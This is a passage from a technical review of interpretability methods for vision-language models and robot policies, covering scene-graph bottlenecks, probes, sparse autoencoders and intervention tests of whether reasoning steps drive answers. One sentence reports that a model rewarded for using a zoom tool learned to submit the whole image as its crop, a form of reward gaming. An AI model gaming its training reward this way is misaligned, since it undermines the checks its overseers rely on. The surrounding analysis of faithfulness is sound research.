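The rule takes only the words as input, so this is a hard bottleneck. Wüst and colleagues also ran a control that most such studies lack, in which they gave the vision-language model the word lists and had it find the rule itself, without the search. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets, where guessing gives 50 percent.

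| Model | Images | Word lists, no search | Word lists and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 | 56.6 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 58.5 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 56.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4 | 56.0 | 68.9 |

The readable representation alone left average accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and the gain came from the search. The middle figure for Qwen3 is unreliable because the model failed to finish its answer in more than 60 percent of cases. The readable representation helped here by allowing the use of a precise search algorithm, which cannot run on visual tokens.

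Much of the gain also comes from one set of artificial scenes, CLEVR-Hans3, where the models performed at chance without the search and reached 66 to 86 percent with it. On the four datasets of real photographs, the average gain was about 10 points for InternVL3-8B but only 2 to 3 for the other four models. On CLEVR-Hans3, the search with a non-reasoning GPT-5 scored 68.3 percent, against 65.0 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, a difference of two images in a single run on a 60-image test.

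The rules are easy to audit. For a task about people carrying surfboards, one rule required only that someone be "holding" something. It fit all the examples, but a reader can see that it leaves out the surfboard. Wüst and colleagues also noticed that Qwen3's rules for CLEVR-Hans3 depended on the colors red and gold, which were irrelevant. They deleted those two words from the vocabulary, which raised accuracy by 13.3 points. An end-to-end model has no such vocabulary to edit. The gain is probably inflated, because they chose the edit after studying results on the same three tasks.

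#### Language models that write logical rules

Eiter and colleagues had language models extend a system's reasoning rules. The rules are written in answer-set programming, a language in which a solver derives conclusions from facts and if-then statements. They started from complete rule sets for GQA, CLEVR and a dataset of transit-style maps, and deleted every rule that mentioned a particular operation. A language model then received up to ten worked examples and proposed replacements. The solver tested each proposal, returned errors for correction and rejected rules that caused earlier examples to fail.

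The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, restored average accuracy to 99.9 percent on GQA, 100 on CLEVR and 98.5 on the maps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 88.5, 94.1 and 86.8. All the models received correct symbolic versions of the scenes and questions, so these scores measure rule writing without any vision errors and aren't comparable with an end-to-end model's GQA score. Together with the hand-checked errors in VisProg, they suggest that strong language models can already write most of the logic and that perception is the weaker component.

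Correct rules can still be hard to read if some are redundant, because an auditor would have to work out which ones. For the CLEVR operation "unique", GPT-4o produced an average of 8.8 rules that Eiter and colleagues could delete without changing any answer in their sample.

### How small errors in a graph add up

A scene graph from a detector has some wrong objects and some wrong relations, and a program that follows a path through the graph needs every item on the path to be right. Suppose that each object, with its relevant attributes, is correct with probability 0.97 and each relation with probability 0.95. If errors are independent, a path through n objects has n − 1 relations, and the chance that all of it is correct is

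P = 0.97ⁿ · 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The question about the apple on the white table involves two objects and one relation, so P is 0.97² × 0.95, or about 89 percent. The last column of the table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions, assuming a faulty path still gives the right answer half the time.

| Objects on the path | Fully correct path | Correct yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 94.7% |
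| 3 | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 85.0% |

With five objects, error rates of 3 and 5 percent make almost a third of the paths faulty. Half of these faulty paths still lead to the right answer, so more than one in six correct answers comes from a faulty path. Someone who uses the graph as an explanation would be misled in those cases.

Real errors aren't independent. A blurred photograph can cause several at once, which concentrates them in fewer images and makes the average path more reliable than the formula implies. Keeping several candidates with their probabilities, as Wan and colleagues do in training, also limits the damage from a wrong first choice. An end-to-end model can misperceive things too, but it doesn't have to choose one interpretation of each object before it starts to reason.

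### Scene graphs used only in training

Three methods from 2026 avoid this compounding by using scene graphs to train a model that still receives the image when it answers. Their graphs are not bottlenecks, so any accuracy gain from them is evidence about training data.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, built graphs automatically with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model and a depth estimator. A language model then used the graphs to write 120,000 training examples, many with a reasoning trace that names each object and gives its bounding box and depth. When asked whether a jar is left or right of a pitcher, the trained model writes that the jar spans horizontal positions 564 to 671 and the pitcher 770 to 908, so the jar is on the left. An auditor can check those numbers against the picture, but needs intervention tests to find out whether such a trace causes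 the answer.

The experiments break down the gain for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Each row adds to the setup in the row above. V* tests perception of small details, and the two parts of CVBench test spatial understanding.

| Training | V* | CVBench-2D | CVBench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Questions and answers made from the graphs | 79.1 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Traces with names, boxes and depths | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
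| Reinforcement learning on answers and format | 85.9 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Rewards for relevant, correctly located objects | 89.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |

On V*, about half of the 13.6-point gain came from the traces and the object rewards. The rest came from ordinary training on answers and format, including 20,000 reinforcement learning examples from V*'s own training set. Training on answers alone produced more than half of the gain on CVBench-2D. On CVBench-3D, the whole gain came from the graph-style steps.

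The object names, the most readable part of the trace, had little effect. Traces with names but no coordinates scored 79.9 on V* and slightly below the answer-only model on both parts of CVBench. Yang and colleagues also found that rewarding correct object locations without rewarding relevance lowered all three scores. They suspect that the model learned to list conspicuous but irrelevant objects. Every line of a trace can therefore be accurate even if the trace explains poorly how to reach the answer.

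*SSR* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model for answering spatial questions about video and uses drawing scene graphs as a training exercise. The model receives the positions of two objects on a 10 by 10 grid, such as [5, 5] and [5, 3], and has to place a third. Each new object is located relative to two earlier ones, so these small maps together determine the layout of a room. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 73.9 on the spatial benchmark VSI-Bench, above much larger models. It also has a second visual branch that supplies 3D features, so the score doesn't isolate the benefit of the graphs.

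Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use graphs to produce wrong reasoning on purpose. GPT-4o creates a graph for each training image, and the model being trained writes its reasoning from that graph. The researchers then damage the graph, for example by swapping the two objects in a relation or deleting one that matters, and generate reasoning from the damaged version. They train the model to prefer the reasoning from the original graph.

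The largest reported gain is 24 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false assumptions. Imitation of the correct reasoning accounts for 19 of those points, and the damaged graphs add the other 5. The starting score of 34 percent is well below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions, so the original model probably lost many points because of how it formatted its answers. Across the five models tested, the damaged graphs added between 2.5 and 7.5 points on this benchmark. On GQA, whose questions come from scene graphs, the full procedure changed the models' scores by between −0.4 and +0.6 points.

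## Observational studies of what can be read from end-to-end models

Researchers have several ways to extract information from an end-to-end model's unlabeled vectors after training. These methods leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. A built-in bottleneck is therefore worth a loss of accuracy only if an auditor can learn enough from it that these methods would miss.

### Three ways to read a vector

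An auditor can train a linear probe to check whether the visual token h for a patch of the red apple in the kitchen photograph contains the patch's color. The probe is the same kind of classifier that served as a baseline for concept bottlenecks, and it is trained on tokens like this one, with labels such as "red" and "green". If it is accurate on new photographs, the tokens contain color in a form that a linear function can read. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* that a failed probe shows only that the information isn't linearly readable, and that even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The auditor also has to know in advance what to look for and have labels for it.

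A sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model's activations needs no labels to find features, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. But it reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and the names given to its features can be wrong.

The third method, the logit lens, projects the token onto the vocabulary,

scores = U h

where U is the matrix that the language model uses to choose its next word. The highest-scoring words for the apple patch might be "apple" and "red". This takes no training. However, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, note that only the later layers represent things in a form that U can read, so the method is blind in the early layers, where the model starts to combine image and text.

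### Where visual tokens start to resemble language

Venhoff and colleagues connected a frozen CLIP model to a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model by training a single matrix between them. At each of Gemma's 26 layers, they used a text-trained sparse autoencoder, like those VISTA uses, and measured how well it reconstructed the visual tokens, how many features it needed, and the matching rate of its three strongest features.

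All three measures leveled off around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens align with language features from there on but not in earlier layers. The dictionary holds only features that Gemma uses for text, so the misalignment doesn't show that tokens in earlier layers contain less information about the image.

The model they studied was also weak, scoring 39.6 percent on GQA. Hudson and Manning's text-only model scored higher, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.0. Most vision-language models are more accurate partly because training also adjusts the language model, and a text dictionary may fit an adjusted model less well. Layer 18 is also not a general rule, since Kravets and colleagues found that visual tokens in one unconstrained LLaMA model stayed hard to reconstruct at every layer.

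Late layers pose another problem for an auditor, because the model may already have copied what it needs out of the visual tokens. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tracked this in two versions of LLaVA on six kinds of GQA question. At each layer they averaged the image tokens into one vector, X_V, and the question tokens into another, X_L, and split the information about the answer Y into four parts:

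I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is the information that both vectors contain, U_V and U_L are the information unique to each vector, and S is the information available only from the two combined. At the last layer, U_L made up about 82 percent of the total and U_V about 6 percent. The main shift occurred around layers 18 to 20 of 32.

The question tokens come after the image tokens and can absorb information from them, which then counts as language, so the 82 percent doesn't mean that LLaVA mostly ignores the picture. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image, U_V rose, as expected if visual information could no longer move across. The 6 percent is probably too low, because averaging hundreds of image tokens removes most of their information about location. Even so, an auditor who reads only the visual tokens in late layers could get an accurate description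 of the image from information that no longer affects the answer.

### Structure that has no word

Vocabulary readings are poorly suited to facts that no single word expresses. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts with independent component analysis, which chooses directions so that the tokens' scores along them are as statistically independent as possible. They fitted 740 directions at each layer to the visual tokens of 740 photographs, then checked what the 100 highest-scoring tokens on each direction had in common.

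In Qwen3-VL, one direction responded to broccoli and another to zebras. Others responded to the upper left of the image, whatever was there, or to black regions of different objects. In Qwen's deeper layers, position directions became much more common and object directions became rarer. LLaVA and Gemma had fewer position directions throughout. An auditor who relied on the vocabulary could therefore miss much of what is easiest to separate in Qwen's late layers.

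It's unclear how much she would miss, since Kitano and colleagues didn't compare their directions with vocabulary readings of the same tokens. A direction for "upper left" may reflect only the position code the model attaches to each token, not anything it detected in the photograph. The evidence on color consists of examples. Individual directions can also change when the analysis starts from a different random seed. Kitano and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that the model uses any of these directions.

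### Sparse features in CLIP

A feature is easier to name if the images that activate it resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), turned this into a score. For feature k,

MS_k = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where the sums cover all pairs of different images, aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is how similar a separate image network rates images n and m. A feature that responds only to koalas scores close to 1. CLIP's own coordinates did very badly, with a best score of 0.01 at every layer tested, while the best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 1.00.

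Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing 71 people pairs of image sets, each set from one feature, and asking which set was more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score on 82.8 percent of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 100 percent for the largest differences in score but only 56.6 percent for differences below 0.1. The overall figure weights all sizes of difference equally, so it would be lower for a typical pair of features if most pairs have similar scores. The study shows that people see the images as alike, but the researchers didn't ask them to name a feature or to use one to predict a model's output.

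Clearer features also came with worse reconstruction. The autoencoder explained 31.3 percent of the variance in CLIP's activations with one active feature per vector, 66.8 percent with twenty, and 74.9 percent with fifty. Pach and colleagues chose twenty, which leaves about a third of the variance unreadable to an auditor.

They then attached an autoencoder to LLaVA's vision encoder and changed one feature at a time. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote about the color white. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem gradually became about pencils. The table gives results for 100 features, in percent, alongside those for a common alternative, steering with the difference between average activations.

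| Test | Sparse feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Added concept appears and LLaVA still follows the prompt | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Suppressed concept disappears and unrelated images stay correct | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The sparse features caused fewer unintended effects, but about half of the changes still failed. Some features had no clear effect on LLaVA, and a feature for golden retrievers could produce any kind of dog. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly found that a fitting name is a poor guide to a feature's influence.

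### Information that the language model can't use

Reading the vision encoder can also be misleading because the language model may not use the information the encoder contains. Tartaglini and colleagues built a test called FUGU from 768 simple scatter plots with up to 16 colored shapes. Models are asked for the number of points, the coordinates of one, the distance between two, the highest or lowest, and the average. In all three models tested, linear probes recovered the coordinates from the vision encoder with 100 percent accuracy, even for combinations of x and y that the probes hadn't trained on. Yet LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision got only about 20 percent right when they had to list the coordinates in crowded plots.

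| Model | Probe accuracy inside the language model | FUGU score before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (11B) | Rises with depth but stays below the encoder's | 54.2 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | Drops sharply and doesn't recover | 59.4 | 77.9 |
| InternVL3 (14B) | Stays fairly high | 67.1 | 85.9 |

LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially when given the correct coordinates as text, so a large part of their difficulty was reading the numbers from the image, not doing the arithmetic. Tartaglini and colleagues, who ran this test, attribute the difficulty to the hand-off from vision to language. Their explanation is likely correct, though the comparison favors the probes, which were trained on 1,200 plots of exactly this kind.

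The same experiment shows that a readable link would help with some tasks but not others. On plots of 16 to 128 points, the models had to judge a correlation, assign a point to a cluster, choose the type of curve or find an outlier. Supplying the correct coordinates made all of these tasks harder. A written list of points is readable and complete, but a language model may handle it worse than it handles the picture.

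Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, tried to separate what the encoder misses from what the language model fails to extract. They had CLIP choose between a correct and an incorrect statement about a chart. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was right 48.6 percent of the time, about chance. They then built a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model on the same CLIP network, frozen, and trained it on 250,000 chart examples. It scored 78.4 percent. A model with a randomly initialized CLIP failed to learn the charts, so the information must have come from CLIP.

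Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's matching test is linear, while a language model can extract information in nonlinear ways. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the matching test compresses the chart into one vector and compares it with a caption, while LLaVA receives a separate vector for each of 576 patches. A linear probe trained on those patch vectors might also have succeeded. Under either explanation, failing to read information from an encoder is weak evidence that the encoder didn't capture it.

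Liu and colleagues also trained a better encoder on millions of chart captions, which raised average scores on chart benchmarks by 2.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for a smaller one. They call the encoder a critical bottleneck. By their figures, though, extracting information from the encoder's output mattered far more at first, since chart training with the original encoder frozen had raised the larger model's average from 25.9 to 53.2. With 800,000 training examples, the model with the original encoder reached about 95 percent on one chart benchmark. That result also weakens Tartaglini and colleagues' suggestion that the failures on FUGU reflect basic limits of the architecture, because they fine-tuned on no more than 100,000 examples.

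### Robot policies

A vision-language-action robot policy takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. It is a useful test case because observers can see what the robot does, and a simulator can label every moment with the true state of the scene.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three such policies and named the features by a fixed rule. A feature is named "bowl grasped" if the bowl is in the gripper at least 90 percent of the times the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5 percent of the times the bowl is in the gripper. Both conditions must hold again on new attempts. The table shows how many concepts had at least one valid feature in the policy π0.5, for one task from each of four simulated suites.

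| What they tried to name | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 |
| Raw coordinates | 16 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Random directions | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Sparse features thus covered about three times as many concepts as raw coordinates. In OpenVLA, another policy, raw coordinates yielded no valid names. Sparse features had a smaller advantage for upcoming movements, which raw coordinates in the action-producing part of a policy often track well, and in one part of π0.5 on a physical robot, raw coordinates did better. Linear probes found every concept on that robot, so an auditor who already has labels may not need an autoencoder.

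Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to raise an alarm when an attempt was going wrong. For π0.5 in simulation, the alarm caught 99 percent of failures, with false alarms on 3 percent of successful attempts. An alarm that used the full activations caught 95 percent, with false alarms on 6 percent. The two were tied on a measure that doesn't depend on the alarm's threshold, and they were also close on most other tasks, so a readable monitor needn't be less accurate than an unreadable one.

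Explaining the failures was much harder. A language model wrote a short note on each failure from the record of active features, but the notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. One weakness is that the explanations rely on which features are inactive. If "gripper closing" is active and "gripper near bowl" isn't, the explanation may be that the policy closed the gripper too early. But a feature can keep its name while being inactive in up to 95 percent of the cases that the name describes. Several features can share a name, which makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

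A feature's name can also correctly describe what the feature predicts but not what it causes. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature to a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, forcing up the feature that accompanied movement along +x reduced such movement from 36 percent of steps to 6 percent. Supervised probe directions also pointed against the direction that would cause the movement, so the autoencoder did not cause the mismatch.

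In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap between the information a policy encodes and how it acts. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Two of the policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Yet when the researchers applied linear probes to the internal vectors of two policies, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly.

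The probes read the vectors of the instruction's own words, and the instruction names the object. Their accuracy therefore shows only that the network retains the name, not that the policy has connected it to anything in the image. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't established the cause.

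*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the same pattern in other policies. A probe identified with over 99 percent accuracy which kind of instruction a policy had received, but when told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts. An auditor who relied on the probe would conclude that the policy had encoded the instruction, but would wrongly expect the robot to follow it.

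### After-the-fact reading compared with a built-in bottleneck

Reading a model after training can answer a wider range of questions than a concept bottleneck, which contains only the concepts its designer chose. An auditor can train a new probe whenever a new question comes up, but she can't tell how much her questions have missed. Sparse features don't solve this problem, since they left about a fifth of the variance unexplained in OpenVLA and more in CLIP.

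A model with a hard bottleneck can answer fewer questions, but its answers depend only on the listed values. Inspecting an end-to-end model can't guarantee that its answers depend only on the values read from it. If removing a feature changes nothing, the feature's concept may still matter. Grant and colleagues found that deleting a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the policy, probably because several features carry the same concept.

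One could try to add the guarantee afterwards by passing on only the autoencoder's reconstruction. Grant and colleagues did this with five robot policies, reconstructing either each token separately or the average of all action tokens. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The first column averages the rates they report for four groups of tasks, and the other two columns may cover a slightly different mix of tasks.

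| Policy | Unmodified | Each token reconstructed | Average reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80 | 7 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 51 | 80 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67 | 66 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80 | 83 |

With the better choice for each policy, the loss ranges from almost nothing to about 15 points. The worse choice nearly disabled two of them, even though the autoencoder for π0.5 had a reconstruction error of at most 5 percent. The original OpenVLA failed every attempt unless the reconstruction was at the last layer. Reading features from an already trained model leaves its accuracy unchanged only while the model doesn't use the result. Making the model depend on it can reduce accuracy more than many bottlenecks trained from the start. Soft bottlenecks such as VISTA make the features fit better but don't provide the guarantee.

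The better approach depends on the auditor's task. She can catch failures by attaching a monitor to an end-to-end model, which doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and the robot results suggest that this already works well in simulation. She needs a hard bottleneck if she has to show that an arthritis grade followed only from ten clinical findings, and she still has to check those findings against the x-ray.

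## Intervention tests of whether the visible intermediate step drives the answer

An auditor who reads a model's intermediate steps needs to know whether the answer came from them. In a model with a hard bottleneck, it must have come from them. But most models that write or draw their reasoning can still use the whole image when they answer, so they could reach the same answer without the steps. Researchers test whether the answer depends on a step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes.

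### Reading a large or a small effect

Suppose a model has to name the color of the apple on the white table. It writes that it should look at the table more closely, receives an enlarged crop of that part of the photograph, and answers "red". To test the crop, an experimenter replaces it with an enlarged piece of the floor, keeps everything else the same and has the model answer again. Over many questions, the effect is

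effect = accuracy with the changed step − accuracy with the original step

When Kravets and colleagues turned cats into dogs inside VISTA, they ran a test of this kind on visual tokens.

A large drop in accuracy after changing the intermediate step shows that the change disturbed the model, but not necessarily that the answer depended on the information in the original step. A model that has never received a blank crop may answer incorrectly because the input is unfamiliar. The cleanest replacement is therefore an ordinary-looking step from a different image.

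A small effect on accuracy can mean that the model ignored the crop, that the full image made the crop redundant, or that the change to the crop was too mild. It can also mean that gains and losses canceled. If 10 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 9 percent go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although the step affected at least 19 percent of the answers.

Training often does little to make models rely on an intermediate step, because it usually rewards the correct answer and sometimes the mere presence of a step. If a model can already identify the apple as red from the full image, using the crop brings no extra reward.

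A model can also depend on a step that doesn't help it. If it answers with whatever color its last sentence mentions, a false sentence makes the answer wrong, but a true one may not improve on what the model could already answer from the image. Comparing accuracy with and without the step measures its usefulness, while comparing accuracy when the step is correct and when it is corrupted measures the model's dependence on it.

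### Crops that models request but barely use

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can call a zoom tool while they reason. To corrupt a crop, they moved and resized its box so that it hardly overlapped the original. To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake, such as a wrong color, into the model's written reasoning. The table shows how many points accuracy changed on V* and on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large photographs. The last two rows are for a model they trained with their own method, SCCM.

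| Model | What they corrupted | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crop | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| SCCM | Text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| SCCM | Crop | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

For the two existing models, none of the crop effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The text effects are much larger, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The text intervention used GPT-4o to make the reasoning support a wrong option, so the model received a wrong answer in what looked like its own words. The misplaced crop only showed something irrelevant. A crop of a similar object in the wrong color would be a fairer counterpart.

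Many of the original crops were also poor evidence. When GPT-4o answered the V* questions from the crops alone, it was right 59 percent of the time with DeepEyes's crops and 41 percent with Pixel-Reasoner's. The two models had answered 89 and 87 percent correctly, so they must often have reached the right answer after cropping the wrong region.

Liu and colleagues blame the training reward, which encourages models to use the zoom tool whatever it shows. SCCM adds a term for the quality of the crop:

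R = r_acc + r_format + 0.5 · r_s · r_m

The first two terms reward a correct answer in the right format. The sufficiency term r_s is 1 if a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality term r_m is larger when an attempt uses less of the image than the average attempt at the same question. Without r_m, the model learned to submit the whole image as its crop twice.

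With both terms, the share of V* questions that GPT-4o could answer from the crops rose to 76 percent. SCCM's accuracy on V* was 91.1 percent, compared with 85.9 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, whose training procedure it extends. On the two parts of HR-Bench, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.4 points. SCCM used DeepEyes's reinforcement learning data instead of Pixel-Reasoner's, so some of the improvement may come from the data. Across all their models and tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy.

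Better crops didn't make the model depend on them much more. On V*, the −3.7-point effect amounts to 7 of 191 questions, compared with 3 of 183 for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops with noise or masking the target object inside them each lowered accuracy by about 3 points, but neither result was statistically significant. The effect of mistakes in the text more than doubled. An auditor can use SCCM's crops to check an answer because they usually show the relevant object, but can't assume that the model got the answer from them.

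### False visual statements before correct answers

A written chain of reasoning can include a false statement about the image and still end in the right answer. Either the model didn't rely on that statement or the error didn't matter for the question. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how common such statements are in four 7-billion-parameter models trained to reason at length.

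Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes a description of the image. It then splits the chain into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "The pitcher is on the right" is perception, while "so the jar must be on the left" is reasoning. The judge checks only the perception steps against the image, and the unfaithful perception rate is

UPR = false perception steps / all perception steps

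"Unfaithful" here means false to the image. The rate doesn't measure whether a step caused the answer.

On 300 chains, the judge's counts of perception steps per chain correlated at 0.93 with those of two human annotators, and its counts of false steps correlated at 0.69. The judge and an annotator could both count one false step in a chain but be counting different steps.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct the chains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first false perception step, and the model rewrites that step up to three times before continuing. The table gives percentages before and after correction.

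| Model | Benchmark | UPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

Correction reduced false statements in every case and usually raised accuracy, but OpenVLThinker's accuracy fell by 3 points, or 9 of 300 questions. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude 3.7 as the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the UPR fell almost as far as it had with Claude, to 2.1 percent, but accuracy dropped to 32.0 percent, 3 points below its level before correction. If false statements were the main cause of wrong answers, the two detectors should have produced similar accuracy gains.

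The accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to the corrected statements, because the model regenerates everything after them and gets hints from a much stronger model about where it went wrong. A control that rewrote a true step in each chain would separate the effect of the correction from the effect of a second try. The low final rates may also be somewhat too low, since two closely related Claude models detect and judge the errors. Of the 5,532 steps that the detector sent back, 2,217 still failed after three attempts.

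### Drawings that mislead more than they help

Some models mark up the image as they reason, for instance by drawing an auxiliary line or outlining an object. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, separated the usefulness of such drawings from models' dependence on them. They assembled 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry to robot manipulation. To keep only problems that need the image, they discarded any that a model could answer from a detailed caption in at least three of five attempts. They then tested four models in four settings:

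- *Text only*: the model reasons in words about the original image.
- *Planned drawing*: the model also specifies what it would draw, but nobody draws it.
- *Actual drawing*: a separate program carries out the instruction and returns the edited image.
- *Corrupted drawing*: the returned image looks natural but is wrong in a way that matters for the task.

| Model | Text only | Planned | Actual | Corrupted |
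|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Text works best for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL, planned drawing for Gemini, and actual drawing for o3, but the two drawing settings lead text by only 1.2 and 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The clearest result is GPT-5.5's drop of almost 6 points with actual drawing.

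Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score one key drawing step in each attempt to locate failures. The models nearly always chose a relevant thing to draw, with average scores from 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but the drawings scored only 0.59 to 0.63 for following the instruction. When a drawing scored zero, accuracy was 6.1 points lower on diagrams and 9.3 points lower on 3D scenes than with planning alone. When a drawing scored perfectly, accuracy was still 1.2 points lower on diagrams and only 0.3 points higher on 3D scenes. A diagram already shows most of the structure a solver needs, so an extra line can add little and may get in the way. On geometry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent with text, 46 percent with actual drawings and 55 percent with corrupted ones.

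On the 3D scenes, the models relied on the drawings but barely benefited from them. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 63.4 percent with text and 63.6 percent with actual drawings, but it fell to 50.0 percent when the drawings were corrupted.

An auditor can't reliably tell from the trace whether the answer depends on the drawing. GPT-5.4 also rated how much each model's later reasoning used the returned drawing. Qwen3-VL scored highest, at 0.87, but lost the least accuracy when the drawings were corrupted. On 3D scenes the rating was informative, since corruption lowered accuracy by 3.5 points where the rating was 0 and by 15.5 points where it was 1. On the other tasks, the rating was a poor predictor of the accuracy loss. More answers changed than the net accuracy loss shows. Corruption altered between 33 and 54 percent of each model's answers, though some of those might have changed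 on a second run anyway.

### Steps made of unreadable vectors

Latent visual reasoning replaces the crop or drawing with vectors that nobody can read. After a start marker, the model stops choosing words and feeds its own last internal vector back in as the next input, typically for 6 to 12 steps. It then returns to text. These vectors are called latent tokens, and the hope is that they work like mental images. Training uses a helper image, such as a crop of the relevant region, to compute a target z*_k for each latent token ẑ_k, and minimizes

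L = L_text + γ · (1/K) Σ_k ℓ(ẑ_k, z*_k)

where K is the number of latent tokens, ℓ measures the distance to the target and γ sets its weight. A later stage usually drops the second term and rewards correct answers.

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated latent visual reasoning as a causal chain from the input to the latent tokens to the answer, and tested each link. To test the first link, they gave two general-purpose models, Monet and LVR, 100 varied questions about images, and gave a third, Mirage, the kind of route-planning puzzle it was trained for. The latent tokens were highly similar across inputs and grew more similar with each step. To test the second link, they replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 on a set of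 real-world questions.

They also tested whether Monet could answer from its latent tokens alone, using 30 new questions about the regions that the tokens should describe. Monet did worse than a model guessing from the question text. With the image, it answered 23 of the 30 correctly. The test is small, and latent tokens without an image are an unusual input for Monet, so the result adds only a little to the evidence from the replacement test.

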